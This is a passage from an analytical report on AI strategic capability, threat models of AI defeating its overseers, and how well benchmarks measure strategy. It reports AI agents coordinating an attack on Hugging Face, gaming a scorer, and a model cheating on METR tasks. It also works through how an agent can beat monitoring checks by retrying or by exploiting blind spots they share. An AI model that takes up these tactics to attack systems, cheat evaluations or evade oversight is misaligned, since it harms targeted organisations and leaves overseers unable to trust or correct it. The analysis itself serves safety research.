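AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the results can't show how often models would do this in ordinary use. Some agents wrongly believed they couldn't solve the exercise within its limits, but others misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. It is unclear when the Mythos 5 agent understood that its actions affected real people. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, the incident is better evidence of its persistence than of its willingness to harm someone.

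### Strategy or opportunism

The Hugging Face attack can look like long-range strategy. Agents divided up the work, appointed coordinators and passed their findings to successors when their time was running out. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received assignments that originated with a single coordinator. Some agents deliberately risked failing their tasks to get information for the others. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, emphasises in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the agents' projects outlasted individual agents and were far more ambitious than the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier.

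On the other reading, a great many agents tried everything in reach. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often joined the attack on Hugging Face with no clear idea of how it would help, hoping to find something interesting. They planned over days rather than years. They never tested the belief about the scorer that their plans depended on, although some worked hard to learn other details about the scorer.

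The agents responded even less impressively to Hugging Face's defences. When the company cut off access, some of the remaining agents assumed there was a technical fault and decided to wait for the service to recover. A strategist would at least have considered that the company had noticed them. The agent in AISI's exercise did better, adjusting its approach when someone publicly challenged its code, but it still failed.

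Opportunism explains most of what happened at Hugging Face, because large numbers of agents can make up for poor judgement. If each of 700 agents had a 0.5% chance of finding a way in, and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 97%. The agents also shared what they found. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack, so one agent's lucky discovery was soon available to hundreds.

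The agents did coordinate, though, and together they did things that none of them could have done alone. Cotra thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. She may be right, but fooling people requires predicting how they will respond, and the agents that mistook a lockout for a fault showed little sign of that skill. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

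Neither incident shows superhuman strategic capability under this report's working definition, which compares an AI with a human team that has the same resources. Hundreds of skilled human hackers with several days and a shared message board might also have broken into Hugging Face, and they would probably have understood why they lost access.

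## Which of these abilities an AI would need to defeat its overseers

The agents that attacked Hugging Face took their overseers by surprise, but people regained control. An AI defeats its overseers only if it reaches a goal they oppose and they can no longer correct the result. If the supplier's negotiating agent signs one bad contract, its managers can switch it off and try to renegotiate, but it would be too late to correct the result if the agent signed so many that the supplier went bankrupt before anyone checked.

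An AI may not need superhuman strategic capability to defeat its overseers, and having it may not be enough. Embezzlers with ordinary abilities have ruined their employers, and an AI with extraordinary planning ability but no money, running on a laptop, would have almost no way to use that ability.

### Strategic parity as the threshold

In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, Weinstein-Raun expects AI to pose an existential risk no sooner than it reaches human-level strategic ability, and probably soon afterwards. He offers little argument for why the risk wouldn't come sooner, but there is a simple one. The world already has many ambitious people and groups, and other people mostly keep them in check. An AI agent that was worse at strategy than those groups, and no richer, should be no harder to contain.

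Weinstein-Raun sees two ways to avoid losing to such agents once they exist. Either their goals must be compatible with human interests, or people must accurately understand the agents' capabilities and enforce limits on them. If someone creates an agent that meets neither condition, he would count humanity as having lost that day, with people from then on "more like pawns than players", even if no disaster followed immediately.

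Enforcing limits is hard because overseers have to account for every set of capabilities that would be enough for an escape. The five parts of strategic capability and three kinds of resource (money, access and extra copies) make 2<sup>8</sup> − 1, or 255, combinations. An overseer who makes an agent bad at persuasion but leaves it with a large budget may have gained little, since the agent can pay for help. Overseers don't have to examine all 255 one by one, though. If every dangerous combination includes access to the outside world, cutting off that access blocks them all.

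A commenter doubted that a good AI strategist would quickly dominate human efforts, because people would be using plenty of other AI tools by then. But the commenter accepted that an AI with better-than-human strategy and $10 billion could do a fair bit of damage. These views are compatible, because an AI could do that much damage without coming close to defeating its overseers.

### Winning by numbers

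The argument for Weinstein-Raun's threshold assumes that an AI has no more resources than the groups it competes with, but Holden Karnofsky thinks it might have far more. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he argues that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone even if none of them was cleverer than a human. He assumes that many AI systems coordinate against humanity, and leaves aside why they would want to.

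His argument depends on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. The computers that trained a system can therefore run a great many copies afterwards:

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{year}}}$$

Here *C* is the computation used in training, *c* is the computation needed to run one copy for a year, and *N* is the number of copies the developer could run for a year with *C*. If training took as much computation as running one copy for 300 million years, the developer could run 300 million copies for one year.

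Karnofsky estimates that there would be several hundred million copies of the first AI system able to do any remote worker's job, assuming it arrives around 2036. That many copies would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. He treats this number as a starting point because the copies could earn money and rent more computers.

The estimate depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. A system that reasons at length before acting uses much more, and if each copy needed 100 times as much, the estimate would fall from 300 million copies to 3 million. That would still be more than all the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces.

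Karnofsky's argument is compatible with Weinstein-Raun's threshold, because every copy of the AI is already a human-level strategist. But it undermines the hope that overseers are safe until a single AI can out-plan the best human teams. The AIs in Karnofsky's example don't need superhuman strategic capability, because they win by having more resources.

Running many copies of an AI substitutes for some abilities better than others. A million copies can search for gaps in a set of rules much faster than one. They may not judge a situation any better, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Hundreds of the agents in the July attack acted on the same false belief about how OpenAI would score them.

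The assumption that the AIs would coordinate is the most doubtful part of the argument. If many companies and governments have AI, each might use its own systems to restrain the others. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power doesn't help if the AIs side with one another, because the contest is then between all the AIs and all the humans. Barak and Edelman expect humans to fight back with AI tools that have no long-term goals of their own. This would strengthen the humans only if the tools remained loyal, and otherwise the humans would lose much of their strength before the contest began.

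Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he doesn't count on people acting in time. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. The comparison is fair, although governments have put down many revolts because they noticed the signs.

### Losing control without an opponent

People might also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because both need people's work. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces.

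This need is weaker in states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and can use the oil money to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state would have similarly little reason to listen to its citizens if it taxed AI companies' profits and used AI to administer and police the country.

Competition could lead people to give up control one sensible decision at a time, even if no AI deceives anyone or tries to gain power. Suppose the agent negotiates 1,000 contracts a day and the supplier's lawyers spend 20 minutes checking each one. The supplier then needs about 42 lawyers. A rival that lets its agent sign without review has lower costs and answers customers sooner, so the supplier loses business until it stops reviewing too.

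Governments could try to stop this by requiring human review. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the companies that profit most from AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion, and so make even more. They conclude that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent the problem.

The loss of control described in *Gradual Disempowerment* requires no hostile plan, but it does require AI that is good at strategic work. A company will let an AI run its negotiations, or eventually the company, only if the AI does the job about as well as a person would. The paper therefore shows that people could lose control to a strategically skilled AI even if it never uses that skill against them.

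The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that this account leaves out resistance. He objects that every feedback loop in such accounts makes the danger worse, as if a society could slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. When customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise cause political upheaval long before any such loss.

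Jedlička is right that people will react, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how often resistance would succeed. But they do argue that it would get harder as people's work and taxes mattered less. A strike is a weak threat if machines can do the strikers' jobs. Resistance could also come too late or do harm of its own, as it does to the bank in Jedlička's example.

### Limits outside the AI system

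Narayanan and Kapoor think overseers are in a much stronger position than this. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they describe a chain from greater capability to greater power, and then to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence mostly assume capable AI will become powerful, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

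*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. If a supplier's bank requires a manager's signature on every payment above £100,000, a cleverer negotiating agent still needs the signature. The guide concludes that controlling AI without aligning it is possible, "doesn't even seem particularly hard", and doesn't require scientific breakthroughs. *AI is not normal technology* argues instead that technical progress on alignment is urgent.

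Part of their case is that organisations test a system in unimportant jobs before trusting it with important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. This argument works well against fears about an AI that takes its instructions too literally, but poorly against fears about a capable strategist, because such an AI would have good reason to behave well in the unimportant jobs.

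Narayanan and Kapoor treat that kind of deception as an engineering problem. Overseers can examine a model's internal activity and use AI to help. If they miss something, financial controls and safety regulations provide further protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect careless companies to lose money. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo has a reputation for caution and the best safety results, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But people notice a car crash at once and can usually find out who caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that harm from social media is much harder to identify and trace. Regulators have acted slowly there, and researchers still disagree about the harm. Damage from an AI that quietly made bad deals for years would be more like the harm from social media.

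Barak and Edelman similarly want more emphasis on keeping AI systems from doing harm, whatever their aims. They list three ways to deal with bad actors: prevention, such as locks; deterrence, such as punishment; and alignment, such as teaching children good values. They aren't convinced that AI will be too powerful for the first two, an assumption that leads much research on loss of control to concentrate on alignment. They suggest that AI tools could help people write far more software that is mathematically proven to be secure, which would also protect against human attackers.

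Narayanan and Kapoor's essay leaves out an important overseer, the military, because military AI involves classified capabilities and needs separate analysis. In Scott Alexander's reply, AI Futures Project names the military, governments and the AI companies themselves as the users that matter most. Customers, auditors and regulators can all discipline a supplier, but few outsiders can discipline an army or see what its systems are doing.

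### When the adversary is an intelligence service

Alexander and his co-authors think ordinary safeguards assume a weak adversary. They borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides threats to computer security into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password and some care with emails will stop most criminals, but Mickens says nothing will stop Mossad.

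Organisations that expect to face a foreign intelligence service try to make sure that their staff are loyal, as well as securing their computers. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies.

Alexander and his co-authors argue that ordinary security depends on three assumptions, and that a hostile superintelligence would violate all of them:

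- The defender can be certain that some tools and people are on its side. Gmail's spam filter isn't plotting against its users.
- No attacker will spend as much on one target as a state could.
- Criminals may avoid arrest for a time, but they can't permanently escape the legal system or change it to suit themselves.

Different abilities would break different assumptions about oversight. Deception would make it unsafe for overseers to trust their own AI tools. The hundreds of millions of AI copies that Karnofsky describes could supply the resources of a state. Persuasion and skill at finding legal loopholes could help an AI get around the legal system or change it.

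The analogy has a weakness, though. An intelligence service is dangerous because it has a budget, trained officers and a government behind it, whereas an AI system starts with what its overseers give it. Without those resources, Mossad's best planner would be little better off than the penniless planner. Overseers can also copy an AI system, run it repeatedly on the same test and examine its internal activity, which nobody can do with a suspected spy.

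Intelligence agencies vet their employees, but because vetting sometimes fails, they also restrict what each employee can see. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this principle, called least privilege, for AI. The agencies' practice therefore supports using both alignment and control.

Alexander and his co-authors largely agree. They consider control invaluable while AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better. They also say control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as they think Narayanan and Kapoor expect. So the two sides disagree more about how strong an adversary the safeguards will face than about the value of safeguards.

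### What different overseers require

The abilities an AI needs depend on whom it has to defeat. In the table, an ability is "needed" if the AI would probably fail without it, "helpful" if it would improve the AI's chances, and "replaceable" if the AI could use other abilities, more attempts or more resources instead. The ratings are judgements rather than experimental results, and they apply only to an AI deliberately working against its overseer.

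| Ability | One reviewer | An organisation | A state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning against opponents | Replaceable | Needed | Needed |
| Long-range judgement | Replaceable | Helpful | Helpful |
| Persuasion | Replaceable | Replaceable | Needed while people do the state's work |
| Deception | Replaceable | Needed if anyone is watching | Helpful |
| Exploiting gaps in rules | Replaceable | Helpful | Replaceable |

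An AI does not need any one ability in particular to get past a single reviewer. It might succeed by persuading or deceiving the reviewer, by exploiting a gap in the reviewer's instructions or, if the reviewer is tired, by asking again. Reviewers usually decide too quickly for the AI's long-range judgement to matter.

An organisation can change its checks after a failure, so an AI that couldn't anticipate the change might win once and then lose everything it had gained. The organisation can also switch the AI off, so concealment is essential if anyone is watching. Persuasion matters less because the AI may already have the access it would otherwise have to ask for.

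A state can survive many mistakes, rewrite the rules and call on far more people, but its power depends on those people. To control a country today, an AI would need the cooperation of many officials, soldiers and workers. Persuading them would be much harder than changing strangers' opinions in a text chat. If machines took over those jobs, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the AI would need to persuade far fewer people.

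Deception would help an AI against a state but may not be essential, because a state that sees a threat can still be too weak or too divided to stop it. Long-range judgement is also helpful but not essential, because the state's own planners can't see far ahead either.

An AI could defeat its overseers without having these abilities at a superhuman level. People with ordinary abilities have robbed companies and overthrown governments, usually starting from a good position, such as control of the accounts or the army. Superhuman ability would let an AI succeed more often or from a worse position. An overseer that gives an AI a finance director's powers should therefore worry even if the AI is no more skilled than a human finance director.

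### Ten checks and five attempts

An AI that gets many attempts needs less skill. Suppose the supplier has ten independent checks on its agent's actions, and each catches one bad action in ten. A bad action then passes all ten checks with probability

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If the agent can make five attempts and nothing happens when it fails, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.35)^5 \approx 0.88$$

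The agent succeeds because the managers block an action and then let it try again. It is no more skilful on its fifth attempt than on its first. If they switched it off permanently the first time a check caught it, its chance of success would stay at 35%.

Real overseers act on some failures and miss others. If *p* is the chance that an attempt passes every check, *s* is the chance that a blocked attempt leads the managers to switch the agent off, and the agent otherwise keeps trying, its chance of eventual success is

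$$P = \frac{p}{p + s(1-p)}$$

| Blocked attempts that lead to a shutdown | Success if each check catches 10% | Success if each check catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35% | 0.1% |
| Half | 52% | 0.2% |
| One in 10 | 84% | 1% |
| One in 100 | 98% | 9% |

The agent has a 35% chance of success under weak checks, even if every failure gets a perfect response. Strong checks with a perfect response cut that to 0.1%, but a lazy response raises it about ninetyfold, to 9%. An organisation that buys better monitoring software therefore wastes much of its money if it ignores most of the alerts.

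The July attack shows how an agent can fail many times and still succeed. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, most of the attempts among roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed, but the attackers still gained administrative access to internal systems. Hugging Face has since concentrated on responding faster, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI concluded that safeguards have to work as fast as the agents.

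Slow responses were a known problem before the attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two 2025 exercises that simulated an urgent loss of control at an AI company. The exercises showed that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind the capabilities of current and near-future models.

The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent. Suppose instead that all ten share a blind spot that covers half of all bad actions, and that each check catches 20% of the rest. Each check still catches 10% on average, but the chance of passing all ten rises from 35% to

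$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8^{10} \approx 0.55$$

Adding another 90 checks with the same blind spot would lower this only to 50%. Ten copies of one AI monitor might share such a blind spot. A log review, a call to the customer and an audit by an outside firm are less likely to miss the same things.

Strategic skill matters most when such a blind spot exists. An agent that knew where the blind spot was would pass every time, while one that acted at random would sometimes get caught. Measured catch rates can therefore be misleading, because they cover only the attempts in the test, and a good strategist wouldn't choose its attempts at random. Similarly, KataGo's record against professionals didn't show how badly it would do against an opponent that had found its weakness.

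Overseers can also have the advantage when the agent must avoid detection several times. If it needs five separate bad actions to succeed, and the managers switch it off after the first one they catch, its chance with the original ten independent checks is only 0.35<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.5%. Overseers can use this by making sure that no single action does irreversible harm. The supplier could cap each contract at £100,000 and delay every large payment by a week, so that the agent would have to get past the checks many times to do serious damage.

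### Does the normal-technology view require AI to be a poor strategist?

Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay relies partly on the claim that AI will not be strategically superior. They write that controlling AI is "much more tractable" if AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people using AI, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. Their later guide relies more on external limits, which they expect to hold even if AI improves its own capabilities. In a footnote, they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps build a better one.

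Some external limits hold even if the AI is a superior strategist, but others may not. An agent with no network connection can't send an email, however well it plans. But a £100,000 signing limit lasts only until a manager raises it, and a superior strategist might well get the manager to do that.

Narayanan may already expect AI to have considerable strategic skill. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which he seems to predict that chief executives will defer to AI on most or all of their big decisions. The executives would keep their legal authority, but it would restrain the AI very little if they almost always followed the AI's advice and couldn't judge it.

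In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with three people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly surpasses humans. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do almost everything else faster and more cheaply than they can. Such an AI would at least match humans in strategic ability.

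Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world won't be normal at all if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. They think this is unlikely, because they expect an AI to need long experience of the real world before it could reach that level. If strong AGI arrived more gradually, they think their framework might remain helpful along the way, but they don't claim to foresee the end point.

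Their view therefore depends on denying that AI will soon match the best humans at everything, including strategy, but not on denying that it ever will. *AI 2027* gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for strong AGI, which makes much of the dispute about whether people can govern AI a dispute about timing.

The statement also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments for control. Both sides expect AI systems to remain misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. If so, passing tests in unimportant jobs is poor evidence that an AI is safe in important ones. Both sides conclude that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They disagree about what happens later. Narayanan and Kapoor think controls other than alignment will help to manage AI, while the *AI 2027* side expects those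 controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

Overseers could in principle control an AI that was better at strategy than they were, if they kept it in a weak enough position. A beginner can beat a chess champion who starts with only a king and a few pawns. Outside chess, nobody knows how large the handicap would have to be. People also have a financial reason to keep reducing it, because an AI with more money and authority can do more useful work.

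Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". The prescription could still hold if a superior strategist arrived, provided that people followed it, but it is less certain that they would. The supplier's managers might be determined to review every contract and still start to waver the first time a rival's unsupervised agent closed a deal in an hour.

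## Whether current measures track strategic capability

The supplier's managers would find it easier not to follow a rival's example if they knew how good their own agent was at strategy. Developers and independent testers publish plenty of scores, but most measure benchmark capability. The managers would have to guess from those scores how well the agent would perform against people who resist it.

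### Four requirements

The working definition compares an AI with the best human teams, from the same starting position and against the same opponents. A measure of strategic capability therefore needs four things:

- An opponent who adapts. The other side must be able to study the AI's play and change its own. Otherwise a weakness like KataGo's can stay hidden behind an excellent record.
- Equal resources. The AI and the humans need the same money, access and computing budget, or the result will mix skill with position.
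- Humans who use AI. The people an AI would have to outdo already have AI tools, so beating people without them proves much less.
- Consequences that unfold over time. Early choices must open or close later ones, so that the test can tell a sound plan from one that only looks good at the start.

A measure could fail all four and still be useful if models that score well on it are also good strategists, just as shoe size can be used to estimate height.

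### Time horizons and cheating

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The best-known version uses over a hundred coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The testers fit a curve of roughly this form to a model's successes and failures:

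$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with an 8-hour horizon completes 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates, depending on how it scored cheating. The model often cheated, which by METR's definition means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Counting those attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Leaving them out gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

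METR considers none of these figures robust. The longest figure is much longer than any task in the suite, so it depends almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve. METR concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals at software and research.

Finding gaps in rules is one of the five parts of strategic capability, so the standard score, which marks cheating as failure, can record a strategic success as a failure. Marking cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure software skill. Counting it as success wouldn't solve the problem, because the test environment doesn't close the gap after an exploit, as an overseer might. The horizon gives some indication of whether a model can keep a long piece of work on track, which a strategist needs to do, but not of whether it could do so while someone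 was trying to stop it.

### Capability indices and unfamiliar games

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number. It grew out of work by Ho and colleagues (2025), who put 38 benchmarks and 179 models on a single scale. Their model predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

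where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the index estimates difficulty and capability together, it can compare models that took different tests.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on the index in September 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with 150 for GPT-5 a year earlier. The index summarizes well what its benchmarks have in common, but a skill that none of them tests can't raise a model's score.

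ARC-AGI-3 looks more strategic because it puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another that had memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages what it sees and remembers. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models.

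Both results are impressive. A strategist often has to learn how an unfamiliar market or institution works, and Astra evidently learns unfamiliar games well. But the games don't test how Astra performs against people who are studying it too. The 37-point gap between harnesses also shows how much a measured capability can depend on what surrounds the model, which is one reason to measure situated capability separately.

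### Thresholds in laboratory policies

AI companies also publish safety policies with thresholds, levels of capability that call for extra safeguards. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a risk category. The second version, from April 2025, stopped tracking it and left it to usage rules and other policies. The three remaining categories are biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. METR was still using the second version in June 2026, when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't reach the critical level for self-improvement.

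Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Akbulut and colleagues found that evidence for such a threshold is hard to collect ethically.

OpenAI's critical level for hacking comes closest to a threshold for strategic capability. A model can reach it by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI said in September 2026 that Astra was its first model at this level. Defending a network is adversarial work, so the designation is evidence of some skill against opponents. However, it covers only one kind of contest and doesn't compare Astra with human teams given the same budget.

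The policies leave out much of what experts worry about. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed capabilities that could help AI undermine human control, including autonomous planning, deception, persuasion, predicting people's beliefs and motives, awareness of its own situation, hacking, and AI development. A company could find that a model is below every threshold OpenAI tracks without learning much about how well it persuades or deceives.

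Participants in a 2025 meeting at the US Capitol also considered definitions based on benchmarks poorly suited to assessing strategic risk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). The report suggests thresholds such as operating autonomously over long periods or contributing meaningfully to military decisions. These are better targets, but without a test, what counts as a meaningful contribution remains a matter of judgement.

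### Tests with opponents

Unlike these measures, games test models against opponents. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated 39 models on Kaggle Game Arena from 147,015 contests in ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest rating, 424, compared with 361 for Gemini 4 Argon. By the Elo formula, Carbon should score about 59% against Argon.

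Carbon and Argon didn't have equal resources, though. After an adjustment for differences between the games, Carbon cost about 28 cents a turn and Argon about 7. The working definition counts computing as a resource, and nobody knows which of them would win on the same budget.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, that models may have memorised advice about famous games. The researchers wrote a program that invents two-player betting games with hidden cards, chose 50 of them, and had twelve models play more than 40,000 matches. GPT-6 Astra came first, winning an estimated 0.72 chips per game more than an average model in the pool, though the three models behind it were too close to separate. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier ones, so no model had time to work out how its opponent played.

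The table rates these and some earlier tests against the four requirements. The ratings are judgements.

| Measure | Recent result | Adaptive opponent | Equal resources | Humans using AI | Consequences over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon (METR) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | No | No | No | Up to about a day's work |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-6 Astra: 167 | No | No | No | Mostly no |
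| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% | No | No | No | Within a game |
| OpenAI's hacking threshold | GPT-6 Astra: critical | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Game Arena (Plomecka and colleagues) | Gemini 4 Carbon: 424 | Within a match | Same rules, unequal computing | No | Within a match |
| Generated games (Shadarevian and colleagues) | GPT-6 Astra: +0.72 chips | Barely | Same rules, unequal computing | No | Within a deal |
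| Battery simulation (Allen and McDonald) | Best models beat the student average | No | Same company | No | Eight simulated years |
| Metaculus Pros against AI | Pros still ahead in spring 2026 | No | No | Not controlled | Months |
| Persuasion against debaters | AI ahead | Partly | No | Only in practice | Very few |

No measure in the table meets all four requirements. The column for humans using AI has the fewest entries, although it matters most to the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor, who count people's tools as part of human ability.

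### Does general ability predict strategy anyway?

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared component the general factor. If AI models also have a general factor, and it extends to strategy, ordinary benchmarks would be a decent guide to strategic capability.

Scores on ordinary benchmarks share a common factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. Both analyses used data from the company Artificial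 Analysis, so the second is only partly an independent check.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes an earlier study of 29 models in which the average correlation between tasks was only 0.56, and the researchers needed more than one factor to explain the scores.

Part of the general factor is progress over time, because newer models tend to be better at everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of the common variance from about 75% to 60%. Zhu doesn't treat the trend as noise, since newer models are more capable. But two abilities can be correlated across models just because developers improved both over the same years.

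Zhu also found that a single number loses information even about ordinary tests. A model with several factors predicted scores on one benchmark from the other eleven slightly better than one general factor did, even though a structural test on the same data indicated a single ability.

Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover academic knowledge, coding, long documents, following instructions and simulated professional work, and Zhu describes none of them as a contest against an opponent. They therefore can't show whether strategic skill correlates with the factor.

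A strong correlation across all models can also be a poor guide to differences among the best ones. Suppose a benchmark and a strategic test have a correlation of *r* across all models. If someone looks only at models whose benchmark scores vary by a fraction *u* of the original spread, the standard formula for the new correlation is

$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2r^2}}$$

If a benchmark's correlation with strategic capability is 0.8 across all models, and the scores of this year's leading models have a third of the spread, the correlation among those leading models is about 0.41. The benchmark would separate a 2023 model from a 2026 model very well, but it would often fail to identify the best strategist among this year's leading models.

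Something like this may already have happened among ordinary benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the leading component explained 92% of the variation across four benchmarks for eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% for four models released from September 2024 on. With so few models, the fall is suggestive at best.

A few studies have directly compared general benchmark scores with strategic results. Allen and McDonald found that, among the newest models in the battery simulation, those with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, tended to have lower strategy scores. The relationship between strategy scores and LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' blind votes, also flattened or reversed. Both changes depend on a handful of models, and the models in the simulation don't compete against a live rival.

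*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) tested models against opponents in eight two-player games, including checkers, Stratego and a game of truth and deception. The highest rank correlation between results in these games and any of nine existing benchmarks was 0.66. This is moderate, but chance in the games would have lowered it, so the true relationship could be closer.

The most useful comparison comes from Shadarevian and colleagues. After ranking models on their betting games, they built six new games with the same software, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. Across ten models, the betting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.95 with pooled results on the new games. They then held each model's LMArena score fixed, using a partial correlation:

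$$r_{xy \cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Strength in the betting games and strength in the new games had a correlation of 0.95. If this were only because both reflected general quality, the partial correlation controlling for LMArena score would be near zero. It was 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 1.00.

This is decent evidence that models have some strategic skill that carries over between small games and that LMArena doesn't capture. It is weaker evidence that general benchmarks miss the skill, because LMArena partly measures which answers people like. Controlling for the Epoch index, or for several benchmarks at once, might leave less of the skill unexplained. Newer and larger models generally played better, so general ability helps.

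The pattern holds less often among leading models. In the ratings by Plomecka and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 226, lower than its predecessor Claude Opus 5, which scored 248, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below Opus 4.6. A single rating can also hide different strengths. In the first release, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly identical ratings, but Opus 5 was stronger in games that reward planning and spatial reasoning, while Sol won their poker match 118 to 82.

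General scores are therefore a reasonable way to tell which generations of models can bargain or bluff at all, but a poor way to choose the best strategist within a generation or to rule out that a model with ordinary scores is a very good one.

### Measuring above the human level

Even a test designed to measure strategy becomes unreliable once the AI is better than the people who grade it. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses the history of chess as an example. In 1970, testers could have asked grandmasters for the best move in each position and counted how often a program agreed. This test would have ranked programs well for decades, but by the late 1990s it would have started to fail because the grandmasters' choices weren't always the winning moves.

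Suppose experts label scans as cancerous or healthy and are right 90% of the time. A system that is always right will score 90% against their labels, while one that copies the experts, mistakes included, will score 100%. A tester who trusts the labels will therefore choose the less accurate system.

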